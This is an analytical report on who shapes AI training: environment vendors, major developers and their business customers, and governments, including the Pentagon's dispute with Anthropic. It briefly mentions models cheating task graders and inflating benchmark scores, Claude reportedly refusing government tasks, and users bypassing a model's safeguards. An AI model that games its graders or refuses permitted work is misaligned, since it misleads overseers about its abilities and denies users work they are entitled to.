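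Vendors also have to obtain material for realistic tasks. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes Mercor looking for start-up co-founders or technical chiefs who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". Mercor told TechCrunch that a few have accepted its offer. The models may learn the coding habits of the companies willing to sell, which are not necessarily the best ones.

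Some vendors set their own priorities before any developer places an order. Mechanize wants to automate all work done on computers as quickly as possible and has chosen software development as its first target, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Mechanize can't make a developer buy anything, but a developer that needs tasks soon will find plenty for programming and fewer for work that no vendor has set out to automate.

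### Selling the same tasks to several developers

A vendor's choices have a wider effect when it sells the same product to more than one developer. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as ordinary ones. If a vendor charges $400,000 for an off-the-shelf package, an exclusive buyer would pay between $1.6 million and $2 million, so the vendor would earn more from ordinary sales once it had five or six customers. ChinaTalk points out that each further sale costs the vendor almost nothing. The package also loses value as models improve, so the vendor has a reason to sell it widely and soon.

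If five developers buy the package with the tenant rubric, their models may all learn to leave out the paragraph on free legal help. A tenant who compared two models' advice would find that they agreed and might reasonably take this as confirmation. If each developer bought tasks from a different vendor, it would be more likely that at least one model mentioned free legal help.

Exclusivity does not stop a vendor's methods from spreading either. A vendor that built a copy of PowerPoint for one customer may be unable to sell that copy to another, but it knows which mistakes to avoid when it builds the next one. Surge AI's website, as quoted by ChinaTalk, offers "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

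### Vendors' own benchmarks

Vendors can also create demand for the skills they sell by publishing tests of them. Mercor (2025) claimed that reinforcement learning had become effective enough to "saturate any eval", meaning that a developer can train a model to do very well on almost any test. It added that academic benchmarks fail to reflect what consumers and businesses care about. If both claims are right, whoever writes the tests that developers take seriously has considerable influence over which skills they train next. Mercor has published its own benchmark, APEX, which scores models on professional work in fields such as law and investment banking, and it can supply lawyers and bankers to developers whose models do badly.

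Turing lists its benchmarks SWE-Bench++ and Code Review Bench alongside its datasets and environments. Turing's *Structure the next generation of model reasoning* offers a private set of more than 900 coding challenges, ready-made data packs, and an analysis that turns a model's output into material for further training. A customer can therefore buy both the test that finds a model's weaknesses and the data meant to fix them from the same firm. Even if everyone acts in good faith, when the same experts write the training rubrics and the test, a model that has learned those experts' peculiarities will appear to have improved.

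It is hard to say how often a vendor's benchmark works as advertising. Developers run many tests, including their own, and they have good reason to be suspicious of a benchmark from a firm that sells training environments for the skills it tests.

### Sales to Chinese developers

In 2026, Forbes and ChinaTalk found that American vendors were selling to Chinese developers as well as American ones. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, Forbes BiH's summary of Anna Tong's investigation, names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as sellers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. Industry sources estimated that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this figure covers data services broadly, and that the sources gave no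 separate estimate for environments.

Chinese developers provide at least $50 million of AfterQuery's yearly revenue, or about half, but they accounted for only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At Mercor's annual revenue rate of $2 billion, that would be roughly $40 million a year. The two firms together would account for less than a fifth of the $500 million, so either other vendors sell a great deal more or the industry estimate is too high.

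ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors with Chinese customers. Its writers saw data showing that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Their evidence on Surge AI is weaker. They cite reports by SemiAnalysis and Forbes that the company sells environments to the Chinese developers Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai. They also found material "possibly indicating" that Tencent is a customer.

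The companies have said little in reply. Some declined to tell Forbes about their business relationships, and others said they do not disclose their clients. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that none of the four answered the New York Post, and that a Republican congressman demanded they give up either their Chinese customers or their US government contracts. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that the founders of Scale AI and Micro1 criticised Mercor's Chinese sales, and that Mercor's chief executive responded by denying that he had helped anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both founders built firms that compete with Mercor, so they have an interest in criticising it.

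These sales are the best evidence that vendors can carry the same training choices between rival developers, and even between rival countries. But they suggest that the choices may not start with the vendor. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, because a purchase by a leading developer is a sign that the tasks work. In such cases, the American customer's judgement about which skills are worth buying spreads along with the vendor's rubric.

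### Hundreds of authors

Even if those who build the tasks hold the power, perhaps no one in particular holds it. Dzieza follows a copywriter he calls Katya, who lost work to AI and then took a job with Mercor. She joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging them. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it later. Her managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or for what purpose. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled.

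The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about government officials, and training tasks are an extreme case of it. Suppose a vendor hires 300 lawyers to write ten tasks each, and 270 of them come from commercial firms and write about the work they know. Of the 3,000 tasks the developer receives, 2,700 concern companies' legal problems. Its model becomes much better at helping companies than at helping tenants or asylum seekers, although none of the lawyers chose this and each may have written ten excellent tasks.

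Thompson thought that people are still responsible for what they contribute if they knew, or should have known, what would come of it. Katya could hardly have known, since her managers withheld the client's name and the purpose of the work. The vendor's managers decided whom to recruit and could have counted the tasks by subject, as could the developer after delivery. The managers and the developer are much better placed to answer for the imbalance than any of the contractors, even though they wrote none of the tasks.

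### Few customers and many competitors

The main weakness of the case for vendors is that dozens of them sell to the few companies that train frontier models. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, an article for The Information, judges that data-labelling companies are important but "not absolutely crucial", and notes that customers have cut their spending from time to time. The Information has also reported that Mercor's fast growth relies on the biggest AI companies. A vendor that relies on a few large customers will usually change a rubric if one of them objects. Customers can also withdraw quickly, as Meta did when it paused its contracts with Mercor within days of a data breach in 2026.

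Developers also have alternatives to vendors. In TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that all the big AI developers build environments in-house, although they also look for outside vendors because the work is complex. Software companies such as Salesforce know their own products better than any vendor does, so they are natural partners for building tasks around them. ChinaTalk expects that once models are good enough, developers will use them to create simple office environments instead of paying a vendor.

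Good tasks are scarce, however, which gives capable vendors some bargaining power. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. A researcher at an AI developer complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments", many of them buggy copies of websites. A developer that has found a reliable supplier of medical tasks may therefore hesitate to drop it over a few questionable criteria.

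A customer can also quietly leave a vendor's tasks out of training, so it is difficult to say that the vendor decides what a model learns. Invisible stresses on its sales page how much reward design matters, but it also promises environments "designed for your priorities".

Developers therefore have more control than vendors over which subjects a model studies and for how long. They have less control over the standards within a subject, because they usually check only whether a model can cheat the grader and whether a task is too easy or too hard. The tenant rubric would pass both checks despite its faults. Changing vendors might not help, since the new one would probably recruit from the same law firms.

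A developer could read the rubrics itself. If a contract covers 1,000 tasks with 20 criteria each, a lawyer who spent a minute on each criterion would need about 333 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work. A company that has just spent $1 million on the tasks can afford that. Vendors therefore control these standards in practice mostly because developers leave it to them, and a developer could take back control by paying a lawyer to do the review.

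## The view that the biggest buyers decide

Vendors build the environments they expect to sell, and developers train models in the skills they expect customers to pay for. Whoever spends the most could therefore influence the training mix without writing any tasks. Two groups of buyers might have this power: the few large developers that buy most of the environments, and the businesses that pay developers for AI services.

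### Developers that fill the vendors' catalogues

Mercor's finances suggest that vendors rely heavily on large AI companies. The Information saw documents showing that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make general-purpose AI models. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers. Newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab also buy from it.

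The largest developers' orders could influence their smaller rivals' training. Suppose Anthropic orders a copy of a hospital's records system, and the vendor hires engineers to build it and nurses to write the tasks. A smaller developer that approaches the same vendor six months later may find health tasks ready to license, or at least staff who can write more of them quickly. If it wants farm-management tasks, it has to pay for everything from the start. With only $400,000 to spend, it will probably take the health tasks.

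Kourabi and Patel give a reason to doubt this account. They report that most specialist environment companies work under exclusive contracts, so a smaller developer can't license what Anthropic has bought for itself alone. Exclusive orders could still limit that developer's options, because almost all these companies have fewer than 20 employees and concentrate on one to three customers. A company that spends a year writing coding tasks for Anthropic can't build accounting tasks for anyone else that year.

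Kourabi and Patel also think Anthropic wants many competing vendors so that environments become a cheap commodity. If this works, prices should fall first in the fields where Anthropic buys, which would give smaller developers another reason to follow it.

### Anthropic's reported budget

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks.

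The investor Wing VC gives a much lower estimate of Anthropic's actual contracts. Its *RL Environments for Agentic AI* calls Anthropic the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments, but puts the company's spending at "tens of millions" of dollars a year. Wing VC expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if spending started at $90 million and grew fivefold, it would reach $450 million, less than half the budget Anthropic reportedly discussed.

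The two figures may measure different things. The Information described a discussion about future spending, whereas Wing VC estimated contracts with certain kinds of vendor. The larger figure might also include experts' pay or environments built in-house. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments combined in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, but it is a cryptocurrency news site and so a weak source on this subject. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more than Anthropic on data overall, which could be true even if Anthropic is the largest buyer of environments.

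It remains unknown whether Anthropic approved the $1 billion, how much it spent, or which skills the money went to. Even $1 billion is small compared with its computing costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of computing power for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026.

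Even the lower estimate would give Anthropic a good deal of influence over its suppliers, since one $5 million contract could pay the staff of a 20-person company for a year. But Anthropic is itself a developer, so this influence strengthens the case that developers decide. It suggests that a few large developers affect their rivals' training mixes as well as their own.

### Businesses that pay for AI services

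Business customers are a separate source of pressure, and Anthropic's filing to sell shares suggests how large it is. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five unnamed customers provided roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first six months, so those five must have paid about $4 billion or more. Many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. If one of the five complained that Claude kept breaking its spreadsheets, Anthropic would have a strong reason to buy more spreadsheet tasks for training.

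The way customers pay may also affect which skills look attractive. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that usage fees made up $13.1 billion of the $16.3 billion, or about 80%. A coding agent that works on a company's software all night produces a large bill, while a tenant's question about a deposit produces almost nothing. Charging by use gives Anthropic a reason to favour skills that involve heavy use of its models, regardless of their value to the user.

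Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the same six months, but the three companies mostly act as intermediaries rather than customers. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). They could still put pressure on Anthropic, since they also supply its computing power and could promote their own models instead.

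Business demand seems to have reached the market for training environments, and Barber and Denain's interviewees expected office workflows to be a main focus there. The Information reports that developers are teaching models to use software from Salesforce (customer records), Zendesk (customer support) and Cerner (health records). Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, adds that Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells environments for this kind of training, has reached a valuation of $750 million.

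Customer demand explains only part of this growth, because the founder who predicted it thought developers wanted work that was quantifiable as well as valuable. A company might most want a model that can calm an angry client, but the developer might still train it to do expense reports because a program can check them.

Customers also tend to arrive after a developer has chosen which skills to focus on. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with attracting business customers. The company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025. Customers then gave Anthropic a reason to keep improving at coding, but someone at the company had chosen to focus on it before they were paying much for it.

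### Partnerships with software companies

Some businesses have closer relationships with developers than ordinary customers. Barber and Denain list Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify, which hosts online shops, and Stripe, which processes payments. They think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks, but they don't know the details.

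A partnership need not involve training. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic's link to Benchling as a ready-made connector that lets Claude work with the software, and OpenAI's arrangement with Shopify as a checkout service inside its product. Benchling might only have given Anthropic access to its software, or it might have helped write thousands of tasks, in which case it would have influenced what counts as good laboratory work, as a vendor does.

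Software companies can also refuse to cooperate. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping tool. Google has restricted automated copying of products such as Gmail, which makes it harder for others to build realistic replicas. A developer can still train a model on an imitation shopping site, but the model may not work well on the real one.

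Large companies can get more direct control by paying for a model of their own. OpenAI sells a service that lets customers with enough data train an OpenAI model on their own tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that the service is unstable and too expensive for most customers, and that many use start-ups instead, which charge about a fifth as much. The customer chooses the training mix, but only for its own version of the model.

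### GDPval

OpenAI chose the occupations in one of its own tests, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), by their economic weight. The test has 1,320 tasks based on the work of experienced professionals, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they selected the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting each task by its relevance, importance and frequency. The published set covers 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

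Total pay depends on the number of workers as well as their salaries, so the rule doesn't simply favour the best-paid professions. A million clerks earning $40,000 each earn $40 billion in total, twice as much as 100,000 lawyers earning $200,000. But the rule gives no weight to unpaid work, so GDPval could never include difficult digital work like spending a weekend completing a relative's disability claim. Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude manual work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, though they plan to broaden later versions.

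GDPval is a test, but it could influence what models are trained on. Patwardhan and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 to check its files more carefully improved its results, and they suggest that training could make models more thorough. In the original paper, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Kourabi and Patel put a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, at around 71%. OpenAI may have trained for the occupations in GDPval, but a generally better model would also have scored higher.

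Test designers can choose occupations on grounds other than their share of GDP. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) does this with 83 further tasks made by the data company Snorkel AI. They add 36 occupations missing from GDPval, including environmental scientists and bioinformatics scientists.

### Revenue as a form of accountability

Someone who trusts markets might welcome the influence of paying customers. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

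1. Customers pay for services that do what they want done, so their spending shows which skills people value.
2. Developers want revenue, so they train models in those skills first.
3. A developer that misjudges what people want loses customers to a competitor.
4. Developers therefore already answer to the public for their training choices, and revenue is a form of accountability.

Economists have good evidence for something like the second premise. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), Daron Acemoglu modelled companies as directing their research towards larger markets and higher prices. In 2004, he and Joshua Linn tested the effect of market size on the development of new drugs. As the American population aged, the number of potential customers for different drugs changed for reasons unrelated to research, and more new drugs appeared where the market had grown.

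The third premise is weaker while developers have more customers than they can serve. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic says customer demand consistently exceeds its computing capacity. Under those conditions, a customer who leaves frees up capacity for someone else. Customers also can't see the training mix, so they can punish a bad result, but they can't tell which training choice caused it.

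This is at best a partial form of accountability by Bovens's definition, because customers can impose consequences but the developer owes most of them no explanation. One of Anthropic's five largest customers could probably get a meeting and ask why Claude is poor at tax work. But it would be asking on its own behalf, and it might well want the model to replace people who would object.

The main difficulty with the first premise is that spending shows what a customer wants, but a customer has little reason to consider costs that fall on others. Acemoglu argued in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that such costs can lead markets to develop the wrong technologies, and gave suggestive evidence from industrial automation, health care and energy. People with little money also have little influence over which skills are trained, however much they need them.

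Suppose a developer can teach its model only one more skill this year, either processing companies' invoices or explaining medicines to patients in languages that few clinics offer. Companies would gain $100 million a year from the invoice skill, mostly by employing fewer bookkeepers. The bookkeepers would find other work but earn $30 million less in total. The medicines skill would prevent $90 million worth of illness, hospital treatment and lost work, but the patients could pay only $15 million for it.

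| Millions of dollars a year | Processing invoices | Explaining medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | 100 | 90 |
| Loss to other people | 30 | 0 |
| Cost of training and running the model | 10 | 10 |
| **Net benefit to society** | **60** | **80** |
| Developer's revenue | 60 | 15 |
| **Developer's profit** | **50** | **5** |

The developer earns $45 million more by choosing invoices over medicines, but society loses $20 million. The loss comes from the order in which the skills are added, since both are profitable and the developer may well add the medicines skill a year later.

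In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that innovators should give extra weight to the effects on workers, particularly poorly paid ones, when governments can't easily compensate those who lose out. If each dollar the bookkeepers lose counts double, the net benefit of the invoice skill falls from $60 million to $30 million. If good benefits and retraining make up their losses, there is less reason to interfere with the developer's choice.

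### The market defender's reply

A defender of markets could answer that the example leaves out other possible buyers. Suppose health insurers bear $60 million of the costs that the medicines skill would prevent. They could pay the developer $50 million a year and still save money. The developer's profit from the skill would rise to $55 million, and it would train that skill first. A government could also pay for the skill as a customer.

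People who pay little may also benefit from skills that businesses pay for. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Tom's Hardware puts the computing cost of free access to Claude at up to $640 million in the first half of 2026. A patient using the free version gets whatever general ability the model gained from being trained to work for companies, even though she had no say in that training.

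The defender's best argument is that a developer can observe its revenue, while a skill's value to society has to be estimated. The $90 million and the $30 million are invented, and nobody has comparable figures for most real skills. A committee that ranked skills by their estimated value to society might do worse than a company following its customers. Every profession that wanted to be automated last would also lobby the committee.

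This reply works better for patients who can't pay than for bookkeepers who lose income. Insurers save money when patients stay well, so they have a reason to pay for the medicines skill. The bookkeepers stand to lose $30 million, but they would have to offer the developer more than $45 million a year to change its mind. Even if they could organise and raise the money, they would have no financial reason to pay it, so the developer would still train the invoice skill first.

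## The view that governments decide

A government can buy AI services like any other customer, but it can also blacklist a developer that refuses its terms or restrict who may use a model. The United States did both to Anthropic in 2026. If developers change their training to win government contracts or avoid these measures, governments have some effective control over what models learn.

Government demands don't always change which skills a model has, though. If a model can write malicious software, a government might want the developer to remove that skill, for example by leaving hacking tasks out of training. It might settle for a model that keeps the skill but refuses most requests to use it. Or it might leave the model as it is and limit who may use it, or for what. Removing a skill and teaching a model to refuse both happen in training, but a limit on use need not affect training.

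### Defence contracts

In 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for military and administrative work. OpenAI's award covered prototypes for "critical national security challenges", a phrase broad enough to include almost any skill.

These sums are modest for the companies involved. Even if the department spent the maximum on all four contracts, the $800 million total would be less than the $1 billion that Anthropic alone reportedly considered spending on environments in a year.

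Government customers have still obtained some changes to models. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that it said it had built using their feedback. The models were more skilled at interpreting cybersecurity data and at languages and dialects important to national security. They also behaved differently, refusing less often when handling classified material. This is good evidence that a government can influence post-training, although the agencies got a separate version and ordinary Claude users may have noticed no difference.

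The American military has also gone directly to vendors. According to Townhall, Surge AI worked with the Air Force on a system to search and summarise intelligence reports, and with the Army on AI-assisted data labelling. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), describes Surge AI's military contracts as small and adds that Mercor reportedly won a US government contract in July 2026.

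### Science and small languages

Governments have been more explicit about the skills they want from civilian projects. In November 2025, President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the US Department of Energy is to train scientific models and build agents that automate research. His order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, in effect an official list of capability priorities.

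The European Union helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project to build open models that work in all the EU's official languages. A commercial developer would have little reason to put Maltese or Irish ahead of coding. The British government has committed up to £8 million to OpenBind, which measures how drug-like molecules attach to proteins so that researchers can train models for drug discovery. In China, the state tries to ensure that developers have the data they need, particularly those working with state-supported industries, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

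In each case a government chose a skill, or at least a field, and paid for part of the work. But the American and European projects are building their own models, and OpenBind produces data for anyone who wants to train one, so OpenAI and Anthropic can ignore all of them.

### The order on "woke AI"

Other government demands concern a model's politics. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and be charged for shutting the model down.

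The order affects at most how models behave, not what skills they have, since training a model to give balanced answers about abortion does not make it better at accounting. It is also hard to tell how much the order changed behaviour. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it had trained Claude to be politically even-handed since early 2024, more than a year before Trump signed the order.

Agencies can enforce the order without learning much about training. Trump told his budget office to let companies comply by disclosing information such as a model's written specifications or test results, and to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where feasible.

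### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US government's most forceful attempt to influence a developer began as a dispute with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, after talks failed, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. In March, the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a designation that let it bar contractors from using Claude in defence work.

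Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful, partly because the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority attributed that designation to the failed negotiations and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements.

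On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

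The designation changed who could use Claude, but the Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. The State Department also switched its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model that Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* called "much worse".

Government complaints may have had a smaller effect on Claude's behaviour. The appeals court cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused government tasks, and HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved these issues. Anthropic could have done so by retraining the model or just by changing its instructions.

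The court's reasoning could influence training more than the designation does. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but said that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

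All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon might be able to use the same reasoning against any of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised a similar problem in March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had objected to Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. Ball replied to Michael that all frontier language models get a character or persona in training, whatever the developer calls it.

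Anthropic warned the D.C. Circuit that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A developer that wants defence work could reduce this risk by training its models to refuse less. Researchers could look for signs of such training by comparing how often models released before and after March 2026 refuse lawful military requests. Even a large drop would be ambiguous, because developers might also reduce unnecessary refusals to please ordinary customers.

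### Restricting who can use a model

The Commerce Department, which runs most US export controls, acted even faster in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday, after the department sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access (Schneider, *Emergency Pod*, 2026). The department was apparently worried that users could bypass the model's safeguards.

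The letter imposed an "is informed" requirement, which the Harvard Law Review explains lets officials confidentially notify a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Between Tuesday and Friday, Fable 5's permitted use changed but its skills did not. A developer that has been through this once may work harder to make its next model resist such tricks, but that would change the model's behaviour rather than its skills.

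### Calls to restrict sales to Chinese developers

A ban on selling environments would affect skills more directly, because it would remove some of the tasks a model could practise on. Several people called for restrictions after Forbes reported in August 2026 on vendors' sales to China. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. He objected in particular to work for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

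McCaul's condition would put the least pressure on the vendors that depend most on China. AfterQuery would presumably keep its Chinese customers unless its government work were worth more, whereas Mercor could drop its Chinese customers fairly easily.

Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that officials can use existing law to stop the sales. He complains that policymakers focus on chips and "completely ignore data providers." In October, the free-market advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy proposed restrictions on advanced proprietary training products. Townhall reports that the group would treat public research, ordinary business information and open academic datasets differently. At a minimum, the group wants federal contractors doing sensitive AI work to disclose when they also serve strategically important Chinese companies.

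The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times objected to McCaul's demand in a commentary, *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026). It describes the trade as ordinary commerce in which American firms offer expert work and Chinese firms offer cheaper, large-scale labelling. In its view, using government contracts to dictate companies' decisions would make foreign customers distrust American suppliers, and restrictions would only encourage China to become self-reliant.

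The warning about self-reliance is plausible. After the US government approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government tried to steer demand to Chinese chips by discouraging its own developers from buying the H200, according to Lawfare. The commentary also claims that China has kept "an open door" to cooperation on AI, but in July the Sinica Podcast reported that Chinese regulators were themselves discussing limits on sending training data and model weights abroad.

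At the start of December 2026, the main US export measures still concerned chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Lawmakers were also trying to add several chip proposals to the annual defence bill. Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes* covers four other Senate bills, one of which would require yearly reports on China's chips, data centres, models and research programmes. Its account of the bills does not mention training data.

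The Commerce Department could act without a new law. HSF Kramer observed in July that American oversight of AI increasingly relies on existing powers and informal coordination. Because "is informed" letters are confidential, the public might not find out immediately if a vendor received one.

### Why environments differ from chips

American chip rules rely on measurable properties such as processing performance, so an official can classify a chip without knowing what its buyer will train. Training environments have no comparable measure, and they are easier to copy and deliver than chips, which only a few factories can make. A Chinese developer can hire its own programmers and lawyers to write tasks, though it may take them a while to match an experienced vendor.

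The purpose of a task is also a poor guide to what it teaches. Suppose a model has to repair a flaw in a web server's code that lets strangers read customers' passwords. It must find the flaw, work out how an intruder would exploit it, change the code and check that the attack no longer works. An attacker needs the same skills except for the repair, so a model rewarded only for repairs may still get better at breaking in.

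The line between an acceptable environment and a dangerous one "can be hazy", according to ChinaTalk. Suppose a vendor sells 1,000 bug-fixing tasks, of which 50 involve security flaws. Officials could ban those 50, but the other 950 would still teach a model to read unfamiliar code and trace errors, which attackers also need to do. If officials banned all 1,000, they would also block tasks about spreadsheets that add up wrongly.

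Officials could avoid this problem by banning sales to particular buyers, whatever the tasks contain. Chip controls work somewhat like this, since the same chip can train a model for medicine or for weapons. Selling a banned buyer an environment that teaches a model to make slide decks would be as illegal as selling it one that teaches hacking. Such a ban is easier to enforce but blocks more harmless trade.

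Export law may suit training environments better than chatbots. It can cover information as well as goods, but Just Security points out that it was designed for separate transfers between known parties. A chatbot produces new answers for users who may be anonymous. An environment vendor normally signs a contract with a named developer and delivers a finished product. The proposed ENFORCE Act would also let the Commerce Department regulate some of what Americans do for foreign AI developers, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Depending on the bill's wording, this might cover experts who write rubrics.

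A ban could hurt Chinese developers more than the price of the environments suggests. ChinaTalk cites a study in which attempts at tasks took up more than 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning, so a faulty environment wastes a lot of computing. Chinese developers are particularly short of the fast memory that this stage needs, and buying environments that American developers have already tried saves them some of it. But they can also train their models on answers from American models, which ChinaTalk describes as much cheaper. A ban would probably slow their progress in some fields without giving the US government any say over what they train on next.

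### Governments and the training mix

None of these measures let a government set the training mix of a leading commercial developer. Claude Gov probably came closest, because agencies' feedback affected a frontier model's skills, but the agencies were asking for improvements to their own version. The Pentagon could remove Claude from military systems, and Commerce could keep foreigners from using Fable 5, without knowing how much of either model's training went to coding.

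China examines training more closely. Every AI service offered to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers must check samples of their training data for illegal content and test whether the model refuses forbidden questions. These checks mainly affect how a model behaves. A regulator could confirm that a model avoids banned political topics without learning whether it was trained more on accounting or on biology.

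Laws elsewhere require developers to disclose some facts about training data or to manage severe risks, and the White House accord of September 2026 covers companies' internal controls. These measures give governments more information and influence than they had a few years ago, but do not specify whether a model should learn bookkeeping before medicine.

### The risk of state capture

A government that controlled training might use that power for its own ends. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that anyone can design an AI regulatory system that would not be a "huge tempting opportunity to control our future civilization", as quoted in Transformer.

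Governments already show signs of applying political priorities to AI. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek, which suppresses discussion of the Tiananmen Square massacre, as an example of state censorship. Trump's order on "woke AI" is much milder and applies only to federal purchases, but it still makes the government a judge of political neutrality. The State Department's new chatbot suggests that officials may accept a weaker model for political reasons.

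Military aims could also crowd out civilian ones. Suppose a government could reserve a tenth of a developer's training mix for public purposes. Its health ministry might ask for tasks on explaining medicines in languages that few clinics offer, and its defence ministry for tasks on choosing targets from satellite images. The defence ministry would probably have more money and an existing contract with the developer. It could also keep its request secret, so patients might never learn that it had displaced the health ministry's.

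Governments at least answer to courts, legislatures and voters, which fits Bovens's definition of accountability better than anything a developer faces over its training mix. Hegseth had to defend his designations before two courts and lost in one. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November 2026, have promised investigations into AI companies and their ties to the White House.

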